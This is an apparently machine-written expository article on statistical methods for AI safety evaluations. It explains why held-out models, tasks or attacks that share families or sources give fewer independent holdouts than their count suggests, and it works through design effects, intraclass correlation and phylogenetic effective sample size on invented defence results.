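# How many independent holdouts there are when held-out models, tasks or attacks are related

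## What held-out models, tasks and attacks are meant to show

In AI safety research, a holdout is a model, task or attack that researchers keep out of the development of a method and use only to test it. The method may be a filter that blocks harmful requests, a training procedure that makes a language model harder to manipulate, or a detector that flags deceptive answers. An attack is a prompt, or a series of prompts, meant to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers often judge a defence by how far it lowers the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that work, on held-out models.

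Holdouts are needed because developing a method involves searching through many variants. A team building a filter tries many wordings, thresholds and training sets on a few models and keeps whichever variant does best. That variant's advantage is partly real and partly due to quirks of those models, so its score on them overstates how well the method works. Scores on a model that was not used in the search are not inflated in this way.

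Each holdout is also another chance for the method to fail, so readers may count "it worked on 12 held-out models" as 12 pieces of evidence. That count is fair if the 12 outcomes are independent. If a worthless method shows an improvement on any given model half the time, by luck, it has a 1 in 4,096 chance of showing one on all 12. But if the models fall into four independent groups, and all the models in a group always give the same result, the chance is 1 in 16. Real models lie somewhere between these two cases.

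### Families, sources and clusters

A family is a group of models that share a base model, a developer's training recipe or a model series. The base model is the network after its initial training on general text. Developers and hobbyists turn one base model into many others by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data), merging (combining the weights of several models) or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). A model's lineage is the resulting line of descent.

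Tasks and attacks can also be related, because several of them may come from the same source, such as a template, repository, data set or generator. Fifty attack prompts that all wrap a forbidden request in the same piece of role-play share a source, and a model that resists one of them will probably resist many of the others. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a test of school mathematics, are 250 questions in several languages.

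Statisticians call any such group of related observations a cluster. Which observations form a cluster depends on what one is counting. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) ran *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, on twenty language models. They argue that anyone who ranks models has to treat each model as a cluster, since a model's many answers are not separate pieces of evidence about models in general. Each model family is in turn a cluster of models.

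### An invented set of results

The table gives invented results for a defence on 12 held-out models from four families. Each figure is the fall in attack success rate, in percentage points.

| Family | Fall on each model | Family mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22, 20, 24, 21, 19, 20 | 21 |
| B | 12, 10, 14 | 12 |
| C | 15, 17 | 16 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

Each figure is an effect, the change that the method produces on one holdout. Two models may start with very different attack success rates and improve by the same amount, or start with the same rate and respond quite differently to the same defence. Judging the defence therefore depends on whether related models have similar effects, not similar raw scores.

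The average over the 12 models is 16.25 points. Estimating how far to trust that average starts with the variance, a measure of spread. It is the sum of the squared distances from the average, divided by one less than the number of figures, and here it is 40.75. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the average of everything the sample stands for. The usual formula divides the variance by the number of observations and takes the square root, which gives 1.84 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets it at 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, which gives 12.6 to 19.9. With only 12 observations, a multiplier of 2.20 is more accurate, and the interval becomes 12.2 to 20.3.

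All of this assumes that the observations are independent, but they appear not to be, since every model in family A lies above the overall average in the table and every model in family B lies below it. Correlation measures the tendency of two quantities to depart from their averages together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear tendency. Averaging works by letting errors cancel. When two models each have variance σ² and their correlation is r, their average has variance σ²(1 + r)/2, so adding the second model halves the variance if r = 0 and doesn't reduce it if r = 1. Miller makes the same point about test questions that come in related groups, such as several questions on one passage of text. The usual formula assumes that questions are independent, so the standard error it gives for such groups can be far too small.

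### Relatedness and leakage

Leakage is a different fault that often arises from the same family relationships. It means that information about the held-out set reached the development of the method. Suppose the developers had tuned the defence on a seventh member of family A. The average fall of 21 points across the six held-out members might then partly reflect that tuning. The estimate would be too high for models in general, and testing more members of family A would make it look more precise without correcting the error.

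Holdouts can be related even if the developers never touched any of the four families, because the six models of family A still resemble one another. In that case, tuning hasn't inflated the result, but the interval of 12.2 to 20.3 overstates its precision. It is calculated as if the six similar models were six separate findings. Choosing development and test sets carefully can prevent leakage, but it doesn't make the remaining holdouts any less related.

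### Three claims from one set of tests

How much harm relatedness does depends on the claim that the tests are supposed to support.

The most modest claim is that the defence lowered attack success by 16.25 points on average across the 12 models the researchers tested. Relatedness among the models doesn't weaken this claim, because the claim doesn't extend to untested models. A company that runs exactly those 12 models has what it needs. Some uncertainty remains, because the researchers measured each fall with a finite number of attempts. If attack success on one model went from 40% to 19%, with 400 separate attempts before and 400 after, the standard error of that 21-point fall is about 3 points. By the same calculation, the 1-point fall in family D could easily be no fall at all. The statistician Andrew Gelman raises a general version of this worry in *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the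 human sciences*. He thinks that even the psychologist Tal Yarkoni's cautious rule, that a finding should hold only for situations very like the one observed, can be too generous, since the finding may not hold in the observed situation either.

A wider claim covers new members of the same families, such as next month's fine-tune of the base model behind family A. Relatedness helps support this claim. The six known members of A have effects between 19 and 24, so a new member will probably have a similar effect. The uncertainty comes from the spread within each family, which the researchers can't estimate for family D because they have only one model from it. The claim also assumes that new members resemble the earlier ones, which may be false if a developer changes its training recipe but keeps the brand name.

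The widest claim is that the defence works on families not yet seen. Safety researchers usually want to make this claim, because a defence published today will have to protect models that do not exist yet. Relatedness also weakens this claim the most, because the tests have sampled only four families, with average effects of 21, 12, 16 and 1. The six results from family A give a very good estimate of the effect in that family, but little idea of whether a fifth family would behave like A or like D. The effective number of holdouts for this claim, meaning the number of independent holdouts that would give the same precision, is therefore well below 12.

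A paper can make the same three claims about attacks: that a defence stops the 300 prompts in a test set, that it stops further prompts written from the same five templates, or that it stops attacks from templates nobody has thought of yet. Stopping all 300 prompts is strong evidence for the first two claims and much weaker evidence for the third.

### Clark's fallacy

Psychologists met this problem in experiments on language. In a typical experiment, a few dozen people respond to a few dozen words of two kinds, and the researcher tests whether people respond faster to one kind. The customary analysis treated the people as a sample from a larger population, but it treated the words as a "fixed effect", meaning that the tested words were the only ones of interest. The psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake in his 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. If the researcher happened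 to pick three unusually easy words of one kind, every participant will find them easy, and adding participants will only make the spurious difference look more certain.

Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, trace the idea to Coleman (1964) and explain why words have to count as a sample. The link between sound and meaning is largely arbitrary, and speakers can combine words without limit, so no experiment can include every word or sentence of a language. Clark proposed analysing the data twice, once with participants as the source of random variation and once with words, and combining the results into one stricter test. Baayen and colleagues instead fit one model in which participants and words each contribute random variation.

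Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments and found that, in extreme cases, analysing only the participants or only the words produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. For a test set at the usual 5%, that would mean a false positive at least half the time. They also found that Clark's combined test was very conservative when the words hardly differed from one another, so it would miss real differences. The fallacy has since appeared in brain imaging. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, most researchers would distrust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, yet many of them readily compare equally small sets of pictures or sounds.

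An analysis of held-out models that treats families A to D as the only families in existence supports a claim only about those four. A reader who takes it as evidence about language models in general makes the same error that Clark described for words.

### When the standard error needs adjusting

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue against adjusting for every grouping one can find to be safe, even though Clark's argument could suggest doing so. They hold that correlation within groups does not by itself call for a clustered standard error, which allows observations in the same cluster to be correlated and treats the clusters as independent. Whether to use one depends on how the units were sampled and how treatment was assigned.

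In slides from 2021, Abadie and colleagues describe a researcher who has a random sample of 10,000 Americans and tosses a coin for each to decide who enters a job training programme. An assistant notices that the data include each person's state and suggests clustering by state. They argue that the researcher should decline, even though people in one state resemble each other, because the individuals were drawn at random one by one from the whole country, with no state left out. In the 2017 version of their paper, they simulated an extreme case in which a population of ten million was divided into 100 clusters, and the treatment had an effect of +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half. They drew 10,000 random samples of individuals. Ordinary confidence intervals contained the true average effect at about the stated rate, while the clustered ones were needlessly wide.

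The answer would be different if the researcher had first picked a few states and then sampled people within them. The states left out would then be a source of error that sampling more people from the chosen states could not remove. The 2017 version gives the same reason for clustering, which is that the population contains clusters that the sample does not.

The algebra fits the three claims about held-out models, though Abadie and colleagues do not discuss them. Let q be the fraction of all relevant families that the researchers sampled, and p the fraction of the members of those families that they tested. Suppose they ran every tested model both with and without the defence, and leave aside measurement noise. For a large sample, the variance of the average effect, multiplied by the number of models tested, is then approximately

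(1 − p) × S + p(1 − q) × B

where S is the average squared distance of a model's effect from the overall mean effect. B measures the differences between families: for each family, square the number of its members, multiply by the squared distance of the family's mean effect from the overall mean, add up the results, and divide by the number of models in the whole population.

For a claim about the tested models alone, p and q both equal 1 and the expression is zero. For a claim about further members of the same families, q is still 1, so the B term is zero and only the ordinary sampling error is left. For a claim about unseen families, q is close to 0 and B counts in full. B can be much larger than S because it includes the squared family size. If each family has six members with identical effects, B is six times S, and each family counts as a single observation. If the families all have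 the same mean effect, B is zero whatever else their members have in common, including their raw scores.

Clustered treatment assignment matters less when every model serves as its own comparison, but it can still occur unnoticed, for example if a team fits a detector once on a family's base model and reuses it on all the fine-tuned descendants. A lucky fit would then raise the detector's scores across the whole family. Abadie and colleagues show that when a whole cluster receives the same treatment, standard errors need to be clustered even if the individuals are a random sample.

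A reasonable objection to setting q near zero is that few organisations train large base models, so four families might be a large share of all that exist. The usual clustered standard error would then overstate the uncertainty. In Abadie and colleagues' framework, which allows for this, the correct variance is a weighted average, with weight q on the variance that would apply if every cluster were in the sample and weight 1 − q on the usual clustered variance. They estimated the relation between college attendance and earnings in US census data on 2.6 million people, with all the states present. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012, the one clustered by state was 0.0269, and the one from their own method was 0.0035. A q of a half or more could therefore be fair for a claim restricted to today's families, but not for a claim about next year's, because none of those have been sampled.

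The results alone cannot settle which case applies. Baayen and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whether a model needs a random term for words, and they test for it, while Abadie and colleagues write that the sample carries no information about q. These positions are compatible because the 12 results can show that families differ, as they plainly do here, but not how far the reader intends to generalise. Families A to D are also not a random sample. Researchers test the models they can download and afford, much as psychologists recruit students from their own university. A standard error for unseen families therefore assumes that the tested ones are like a random draw, and if future families differ systematically, the true uncertainty is larger.

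### Two averages

The invented results have two natural averages. The mean over the 12 models is 16.25 points. The mean of the four family means, (21 + 12 + 16 + 1)/4, is 12.5 points. Both are correct, but the first gives each model equal weight and the second gives each family equal weight.

The mean over models, 16.25, is the expected fall for a model picked at random from these 12, or from any population with the same family proportions. Family A supplies half the models, so it gets half the weight. The mean of the family means, 12.5, is the expected fall for a model picked at random from a randomly chosen family, so A and D each get a quarter of the weight. Suppose the researchers tested six more members of family A and got the same six results again. The mean over models would rise to 17.8 and its ordinary standard error would shrink from 1.84 to 1.35, although nobody had tried the defence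 on a new kind of model. The mean of the family means would stay at 12.5.

For a question about unseen families, 12.5 is therefore the more natural starting point. A company whose products nearly all descend from family A would do better to use 21. Someone who wants the average over all models in use needs to know how much each family is used, and both 16.25 and 12.5 may be far off. The mean of the family means also has a weakness, because a quarter of its weight falls on the single model of family D. If that model had shown a fall of 5 points instead of 1, a change well within the measurement error worked out above for 400 attempts, the mean of the family means would have risen by one point and the mean over models by a third of a point.

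## The design effect and the effective number of holdouts

To calculate the effective number of holdouts, we separate the variation between families from the variation within them. The calculation here is for the widest of the three claims, the one about unseen families, so we treat the tested families as a random sample from a large population of families.

### Deriving the design effect

Write the effect on model j of family i as

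yᵢⱼ = μ + fᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the mean effect over all families. The family deviation fᵢ is how far family i departs from μ, and the model deviation eᵢⱼ is how far model j departs from family i, including measurement error. Suppose all these deviations are independent, with mean zero and variances σ_f² and σ_e². The variance of a single effect is then σ² = σ_f² + σ_e².

Two models in one family share fᵢ and nothing else. Their covariance, which is the average product of their departures from the mean, is therefore σ_f². Dividing it by σ² gives their correlation:

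ρ = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_e²)

This is the intraclass correlation, which is both the share of total variance that lies between families and the correlation between two members of one family.

Now take k families with m models each, so that N = km models in all. The mean effect over the N models is μ, plus the average of k family deviations, plus the average of N model deviations. Averaging independent quantities divides their variance by how many there are, so the variance of the mean is

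σ_f²/k + σ_e²/N

Testing more models from the same k families shrinks only the second term. Since k = N/m, the first term equals mσ_f²/N. Replacing σ_f² with ρσ² and σ_e² with (1 − ρ)σ² gives

(σ²/N) × (mρ + 1 − ρ) = (σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The mean of N independent models would have variance σ²/N, so the bracket is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. Leslie Kish published this formula in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*, for surveys that interview several people in each neighbourhood. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies it to tests of text classifiers, where one person has often written several of the texts. A design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22% wider, since √1.5 is about 1.22.

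Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the effective number of holdouts:

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ = 0, family membership makes no difference, so the design effect is 1 and all N models count. If ρ = 1, all members of a family have the same effect, so the design effect is m and the effective number is N/m, the number of families. For 12 models in four families of three, the effective number falls from 12 at ρ = 0 to 8 at ρ = 0.25, 6 at ρ = 0.5 and 4 at ρ = 1.

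Even a modest ρ can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four commercial language models with web search 120 customer questions, such as who is the best estate agent in Warsaw, and repeated each question five times per model. The outcome was whether an answer named an individual professional. The 20 answers to each question form a cluster, and ρ was 0.258. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, so for estimating the overall naming rate, the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

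The correction changed one of the study's conclusions. On nine questions with exact translations, the models named someone in 36.7% of answers to the English version and 15.6% of answers to the local-language version. A test that treats the 360 answers as independent gives a p-value of 0.000007, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if language made no difference. Correcting for those questions' design effect of 6.49 raises the p-value to 0.074. Żatuchin therefore calls the direction clear but does not treat the effect as established.

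Repeated answers can be much more alike than that. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven models each judged ten times per item whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. On the main set of questions, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt, so the ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

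### Families of unequal size

Model families differ in size, so the formula needs a version for clusters of unequal size. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, derive one by adding up covariances. They assume that all observations have the same variance, any two observations in the same cluster have correlation ρ, and observations in different clusters are uncorrelated.

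The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. If family i has nᵢ models, it contains nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρσ². Pairs from different families add nothing. Adding everything up and dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean over models:

(σ²/N) × [1 + (Σnᵢ²/N − 1)ρ]

This is Kish's formula with m replaced by Σnᵢ²/N, the expected family size of a model picked at random from the N models. It exceeds the average family size whenever sizes differ, because a randomly picked model is more likely to come from a large family. The invented data set has families of 6, 3, 2 and 1 models. Their average size is 3, but Σnᵢ²/N = (36 + 9 + 4 + 1)/12 = 4.17.

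Anglin, following Kish, calls the plain average a reasonable approximation for unequal clusters. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) warn in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* that it gives too low a figure when sizes vary. The error depends on how much they vary, because Σnᵢ²/N equals the average size times 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of the family sizes divided by their mean. For the invented families, c² is 0.39. Sets of held-out models often contain one heavily used family and several single models, which makes the plain average a poor choice for them.

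At ρ = 1 the effective number becomes N²/Σnᵢ². For the invented families that is 144/50 = 2.88, even though there are four families. It is below four because the mean over models gives half its weight to family A, so the other three families do little to cancel A's deviation. If A had 60 models instead of 6, the effective number would fall to 1.2. N²/Σnᵢ² equals the number of families only when all the families are the same size.

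Weighting can remove this shortfall. Gabler and colleagues also allow each observation its own weight, and the mean of the family means is a weighted average in which every model of family i has weight 1/(k nᵢ). Its effective number at ρ = 1 is exactly 4 for the invented families. At ρ = 0 it is 8, against 12 for the mean over models, because the models are then independent but the single model of family D still gets a quarter of the total weight. The choice between the two averages in the previous section therefore affects precision as well as meaning. Equal weight for each family is more precise when ρ is high, and equal weight for each model is more precise when ρ is low.

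### The invented results worked through

Estimating ρ from data starts by splitting the sum of the models' squared distances from the overall mean of 16.25 into two parts. The between-family part is the sum, over families, of the number of models in the family times the squared distance of the family's mean from 16.25. The within-family part is the sum of the models' squared distances from their own family's mean.

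| Family | Models | Family mean | Distance from 16.25 | Between-family part | Within-family part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 21 | 4.75 | 135.4 | 16 |
| B | 3 | 12 | −4.25 | 54.2 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 16 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | −15.25 | 232.6 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | | | 422.25 | 26 |

Dividing each total by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information behind it, gives a mean square. Four family means around one overall mean have 3 degrees of freedom, and 12 models around four family means have 8. The mean squares are therefore 422.25/3 = 140.75 between families and 26/8 = 3.25 within them.

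The within-family mean square estimates σ_e² directly. The between-family mean square is larger than σ_f² alone would make it, because family means also vary with the models that happen to be in them. Its expected value is σ_e² + n₀σ_f², where

n₀ = (N − Σnᵢ²/N)/(k − 1) = (12 − 4.17)/3 = 2.61

With equal families n₀ would simply be m. Solving for the between-family variance gives σ_f² = (140.75 − 3.25)/2.61 = 52.7, and so

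ρ = 52.7/(52.7 + 3.25) = 0.94

The design effect is 1 + (4.17 − 1) × 0.94 = 3.98, or about 4.0, so the effective number of holdouts is 12/3.98, or about 3.0. Using the plain average family size of 3 would give a design effect of 2.9 and an effective number of 4.2. The mean of the four family means has an effective number of about 4.1, so it is more precise here than the mean of all 12 holdouts.

The corrected standard error is 4.3 points, more than twice the 1.84 points from the previous section. To get it, we add the two components to estimate σ² as 52.7 + 3.25 = 55.9, multiply by the design effect of 3.98, divide by 12 and take the square root. Multiplying 1.84 by the square root of 3.98 gives only 3.7, which is too small because 1.84 was calculated from a variance of 40.75, an underestimate of σ². The 12 models come from so few families that they tend to vary less than 12 independent models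 would.

### How well four families determine ρ

The estimate of 0.94 for ρ is imprecise because it rests on only four family means, and more than half of the between-family sum of squares comes from the single model of family D. If the deviations follow normal distributions, the ratio of the two mean squares gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for ρ of about 0.73 to nearly 1. Across that interval, the effective number of holdouts falls from 3.6 to 2.9. The invented data are an easy case because the families differ much more than the models within them.

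Suppose instead that the family means were the same but the models within each family were more scattered, with a within-family mean square of 47. The estimate of ρ would be 0.43 and the effective number about 5. The 95% interval for ρ would run from 0 to 0.94, so the effective number could be anywhere from 3 to 12. Four families of these sizes can therefore be too few to show whether grouping matters. With a few families, the estimate can even be negative, which happens when the between-family mean square is smaller than the within-family mean square. Analysts usually set a negative estimate to zero, but that zero is weak evidence that the models are independent.

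Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. Rutterford and colleagues write that estimates of ρ often have wide confidence intervals, and that allowing for this uncertainty when calculating sample size leads to larger trials. *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes*, a study of five such trials, cites a warning by the statisticians Donner and Klar against overestimating the stability of an estimate from fewer than about 40 clusters, and few tests of AI safety methods could include 40 model families.

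The standard error can be uncertain even when the effective number is fairly certain. The between-family mean square has only 3 degrees of freedom. For normally distributed data, a variance estimated with so few has a 95% interval from about a third of the estimate to about 14 times the estimate. An effective number of 3.0 makes the 12 models equivalent to three independent ones, but three observations give little information about how widely families vary. Anglin simulated a related problem with classifiers tested on texts by 20 people, about 30 texts each. Nominal 95% intervals that used the effective number contained the true value 93.0% of the time, and a further correction for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%.

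A reader can calculate a lower bound on the effective number of holdouts from the list of tested models alone, without an estimate of ρ. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, the effective number for the mean over models is at least N²/Σnᵢ², provided the families are independent of each other. For 12 models in families of 6, 3, 2 and 1, the effective number is between 2.88 and 12 if ρ is not negative. A paper that gives its results model by model lets the reader narrow this range. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* recommends that trials report ρ with its confidence interval next to the main result, and papers on AI safety methods could do the same.

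### Correlated scores and correlated effects

The ρ in these formulas must be the correlation for the quantity the claim is about. If the claim is about a defence, that means the correlation between the defence's effects, not between raw scores. Raw-score correlations are easier to obtain, because they can be calculated from any benchmark that has tested several models, but they can be misleading.

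One reason is that some questions are hard for every model. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models with nothing in common each answer 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones correctly. Across the whole test, the correlation between the two models' right and wrong answers is 0.64, which comes entirely from differences in how hard the questions are. We can't tell from this correlation whether a new training procedure would improve both models by similar amounts.

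Averaging each model's score over all the questions removes that problem, but the raw attack success rates can still have a different ρ from the defence's effects. A family's deviation may be present in the rates both with and without the defence, and subtracting one from the other can cancel it. Suppose the models of one family all start 20 points above average and the defence lowers every model's rate by about 15 points, with some scatter unrelated to family. The raw rates then have a high ρ, but the effects have a ρ of zero because the subtraction removes the 20 points. If the defence instead blocks half of all successful attacks on any model, a family with a high starting rate also has a large fall, and the effects have the same ρ as the raw rates.

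Effects can also be more alike than raw scores. A defence that relies on a marker in the prompt may work on every model trained to recognise that marker and fail on all others. Fine-tuning can push the trained models' attack success rates far apart without changing how they respond to the marker. The raw rates would then have a low ρ and the effects a high one. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a table of raw scores, so they have to estimate ρ from the effects.

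Rutterford and colleagues add that an estimate of ρ depends on whether it adjusts for other variables, and that adjusting for the outcome's value before treatment probably reduces it most. Similarly, if a defence blocks a fixed share of attacks, expressing its effect as a percentage of each model's starting rate could remove much of the correlation within families, though the claim would then be about percentage reductions rather than percentage points.

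The choice of groups also changes ρ. In the study of named professionals, Żatuchin found a design effect of 2.31 for questions about Poland and 8.86 for questions about the Baltic states. With 20 answers per question, these imply ρ values of about 0.07 and 0.41, so the overall ρ of 0.258 describes neither set well. When comparing two sets of questions, Żatuchin estimated ρ within each set, because pooling them would count the difference being tested as variation between questions. For one comparison of languages, pooling would have raised the design effect from 3.83 to 5.35. Zhang and Martinez likewise calculated ρ separately for items with correct and incorrect answers.

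Even for one quantity and one set of families, ρ depends on how carefully the researchers measured each model, since the model deviation includes measurement error. Take 12 models in four equal families, with σ_f² = 50 and σ_e² = 50, of which 40 is measurement error. Then ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 6 and the variance of the mean is 16.7. If the researchers run enough attempts to remove the measurement error, ρ rises to 0.83 and the effective number drops to 4.5, yet the variance of the mean improves to 13.3. The effective number has dropped because it counts in units of one independent holdout, and each holdout has become more informative. Two studies' effective numbers are therefore comparable only if they measured their models about equally well. (Effective numbers based on the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix use a different definition again and generally give different figures.)

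### Comparing two methods on the same holdouts

Grouping can also increase precision. Suppose researchers use a crossed design, testing two defences on the same models. Let h be everything that makes a given model easy or hard to protect, including its family's deviation. The model's result under each defence is that defence's mean plus h plus a separate error, so subtracting one result from the other cancels h.

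If each result has variance σ² and a model's results under the two defences have correlation r, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − r). The variance would be 2σ² if the defences were tested on different, unrelated models. With r = 0.8, using the same models for both defences removes 80% of the variance, so testing both on 12 models compares them as precisely as testing one on 60 models and the other on 60 different models.

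Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, cover both situations with one formula. For medical studies that compare two groups of patients across several hospitals, they derive an approximate design effect of 1 + (S − 1)ρ for the difference between the groups. S measures how much the split of patients between the groups varies from hospital to hospital. If the split is the same in every hospital, S is 0 and the design effect is 1 − ρ. If each hospital's patients are all in one group, and hospitals and groups are of equal size, S equals the number of patients per hospital and the formula becomes Kish's. In their example with ten hospitals and ρ = 0.10, the design effect is 0.91 when the split is nearly the same in every hospital and 4.28 when whole hospitals belong to one group.

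For held-out models, the second arrangement would mean testing one defence on families A and B and its rival on C and D. Any difference between the defences would be mixed up with differences between the families. Testing both on all four avoids this, but the analysis has to account for the pairing. According to *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome*, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error too large by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), or about 15% when ρ = 0.25.

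Żatuchin makes this exception for comparisons between models. Kish's correction applies to the overall naming rate and to comparisons between different sets of questions, such as those about estate agents and those about insurance brokers. But all four models answered every question, so a question that tends to elicit names does so for each of them, and widening the intervals by the design effect would correct in the wrong direction. Żatuchin instead shuffled the model labels among the 20 answers to each question, repeating this 20,000 times. The actual naming rates ranged from 38.0% for Grok 4.5 to 9.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and shuffling almost never produced differences that large (p < 0.0001).

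The exception has a limit that matters for safety claims. Vierron and Giraudeau's model assumes that the difference between the groups is the same in every hospital, and shuffling labels likewise tests the hypothesis that it makes no difference which model gives an answer. If one model names people more often on some kinds of question and less often on others, that variation doesn't cancel, and it makes the average gap less certain for questions outside the study. A gap of nearly 29 points would probably remain, but the 4-point gap between Grok 4.5 and Perplexity Sonar Pro is less certain than its p-value of 0.07 from a paired test suggests.

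The invented results are paired, since each fall compares a model with the defence to the same model without it. Pairing removes whatever made a model easy or hard to attack in both conditions, but ρ is still 0.94 because the defence works much better on some families than on others. ρ can also stay high when researchers compare two defences. To support a claim that one is better on unseen families, they would take the difference between the defences on each model, estimate ρ from the 12 differences, and apply the design effect to their mean.

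## Models related by descent and the limit on what more descendants add

The design effect assumes that all members of a family are equally close and that different families are unrelated. But two fine-tunes of one base model are usually closer than two base models from one developer, which are usually closer than models from different developers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) represents the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, as family trees, each with a base model at its root. Biologists have long analysed data from species related in this way, and their mathematics also applies to models.

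### Why species are not independent data points

Biologists often plot one trait against another, such as brain weight against body weight, with one point for each species. Felsenstein (1985) objected in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* that related species inherit much of both traits from a common ancestor. If eight species form four pairs of close relatives, a test of the slope appears to have 6 degrees of freedom but has closer to 2.

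In Felsenstein's worst case, 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. He simulated two traits that evolved independently of each other, and an ordinary regression still found a significant slope (p < 0.05). The traits showed no relationship within either group, but the two groups differed in both traits, and a straight line always fits two points. Felsenstein puts the number of independent points nearer to 3 than to 40.

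Picking species at random doesn't make them independent. Suppose two species each produce 100 nearly identical daughter species, and a researcher draws 50 of the 200 at random. The sample contains only two independent outcomes. Abadie and colleagues' advice against clustering a random sample doesn't apply, because it concerns the average of an existing population. Felsenstein wants to learn how evolution links two traits, and the existing species are only a small sample of what evolution could have produced.

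### Shared history as covariance

Correcting for ancestry requires a model of how traits change. In the Brownian-motion model, a trait starts at the value μ at the root of the tree and changes randomly along each branch. The change along a branch of length t has mean zero and variance σ²t, and changes on different branches are independent. Two descendants share only the changes that happened before their lineages split, so their covariance is σ² times the branch length from the root to the split.

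For held-out models, the trait is the effect of the defence, and μ is its average over all the lineages that could have arisen. We set the distance from the root to every model to 1, so σ² is the variance of a single model's effect. Branch length measures variance rather than time or computing power, so a brief final stage of training counts as a long branch if it greatly changes how models respond to the defence.

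Suppose k lineages split at the root, and each runs for a length s before dividing into m descendants. Any two descendants of one lineage then have correlation s, so s takes the place of ρ in the earlier formula for the effective number of holdouts:

km / (1 + (m − 1)s)

Dividing the top and bottom by m gives k / (s + (1 − s)/m). As m grows, (1 − s)/m approaches zero and the effective number approaches k/s.

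With k = 3 lineages and s = 0.8, testing one model from each lineage gives an effective number of 3. Testing ten from each gives 3.66, a hundred gives 3.74, and the limit is 3.75. The limit is above 3 because the effective number is measured in single models, and each model deviates individually from its lineage. Averaging over unlimited descendants removes those deviations, so each lineage is known exactly and is worth 1/0.8 = 1.25 single models. Testing one model from each of four lineages gives an effective number of 4, which is higher than any number of models from three lineages can give.

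In the invented data, ρ was 0.94, so the effective number for four families can't exceed 4/0.94 = 4.26. The mean of the four family means already has an effective number of about 4.1, so testing more members of families A to D would add almost nothing.

A tree can also have more levels. For example, three developers might each have two base models, with five fine-tunes of each base model, which makes 30 fine-tuned models. Say the developer's recipe accounts for 0.5 of the variance, the base model for 0.3 and the fine-tuning for 0.2. The variance of the mean, in units of σ², is then 0.5/3 + 0.3/6 + 0.2/30 = 0.223, and the effective number is 4.5. An analyst who treated the six base models as unrelated families would calculate 30/(1 + 4 × 0.8) = 7.1.

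### Why the average may settle on the wrong value

Ané (2008), in *Analysis of Comparative Data with Hierarchical Autocorrelation*, proves that the effective number for estimating μ is at most kT/t for a tree of any shape, where k is the number of branches leaving the root, t is the length of the shortest of these branches, and T is the distance from the root to every tip. In the example above, T is 1 and t is s, so the bound is k/s. Her proof compares the tips with their k ancestors at distance t from the root. The tips inherited from the root only through those ancestors, so measuring the tips gives no more information about μ than measuring the ancestors directly would.

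An estimate is consistent if it converges to the true value as the sample grows. Ané shows that the estimate of μ is not consistent if the number of branches at the root is limited and none of them is vanishingly short. It converges instead to a random value that depends on what happened in those few lineages. A team that keeps adding fine-tunes of three base models will see its average stabilize and may mistake this for accuracy.

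The ceiling can be very low in real data. The effective number was 5.54 for estimating the flower size of the common ancestor of 25 plant species, and 6.11 for a tree of 49 mammals.

Ané advises researchers who can't measure every species to use the tree to choose which ones to measure before collecting data, keeping all the branches that leave the root and as many other early-splitting lineages as possible. In both the plant and the mammal tree, 15 well-chosen species were enough for nearly the maximum effective number, while 15 random ones usually gave less. A safety team with a limited budget would therefore test one model from every separate lineage it can get before testing a second fine-tune from any of them. Because the choice depends only on the tree, the team also has less room to pick models on which the method happens to work.

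The ceiling applies to averages, but not to relationships between two traits that both evolve along the tree. Ané shows that the slope of such a relationship can be estimated consistently, with a variance that shrinks roughly as 1/n for n species. Each pair of siblings gives new evidence of how the two traits change together, even if the ancestral values remain unknown. Felsenstein's method of independent contrasts uses this to turn n species into n − 1 independent differences between relatives. Many fine-tunes of three base models could therefore show whether a defence helps less as models get better at following instructions, but could not determine its average benefit on a new base model. The slope might also differ in a new lineage, and Felsenstein warns that such relationships can change over time.

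### Three effective numbers for one tree

Bartoszek (2015), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, calls Ané's measure the mean effective sample size because it counts only information about the mean. He proposed two alternatives meant to count all the distinct information in a sample, for comparing models of evolution and measuring biodiversity.

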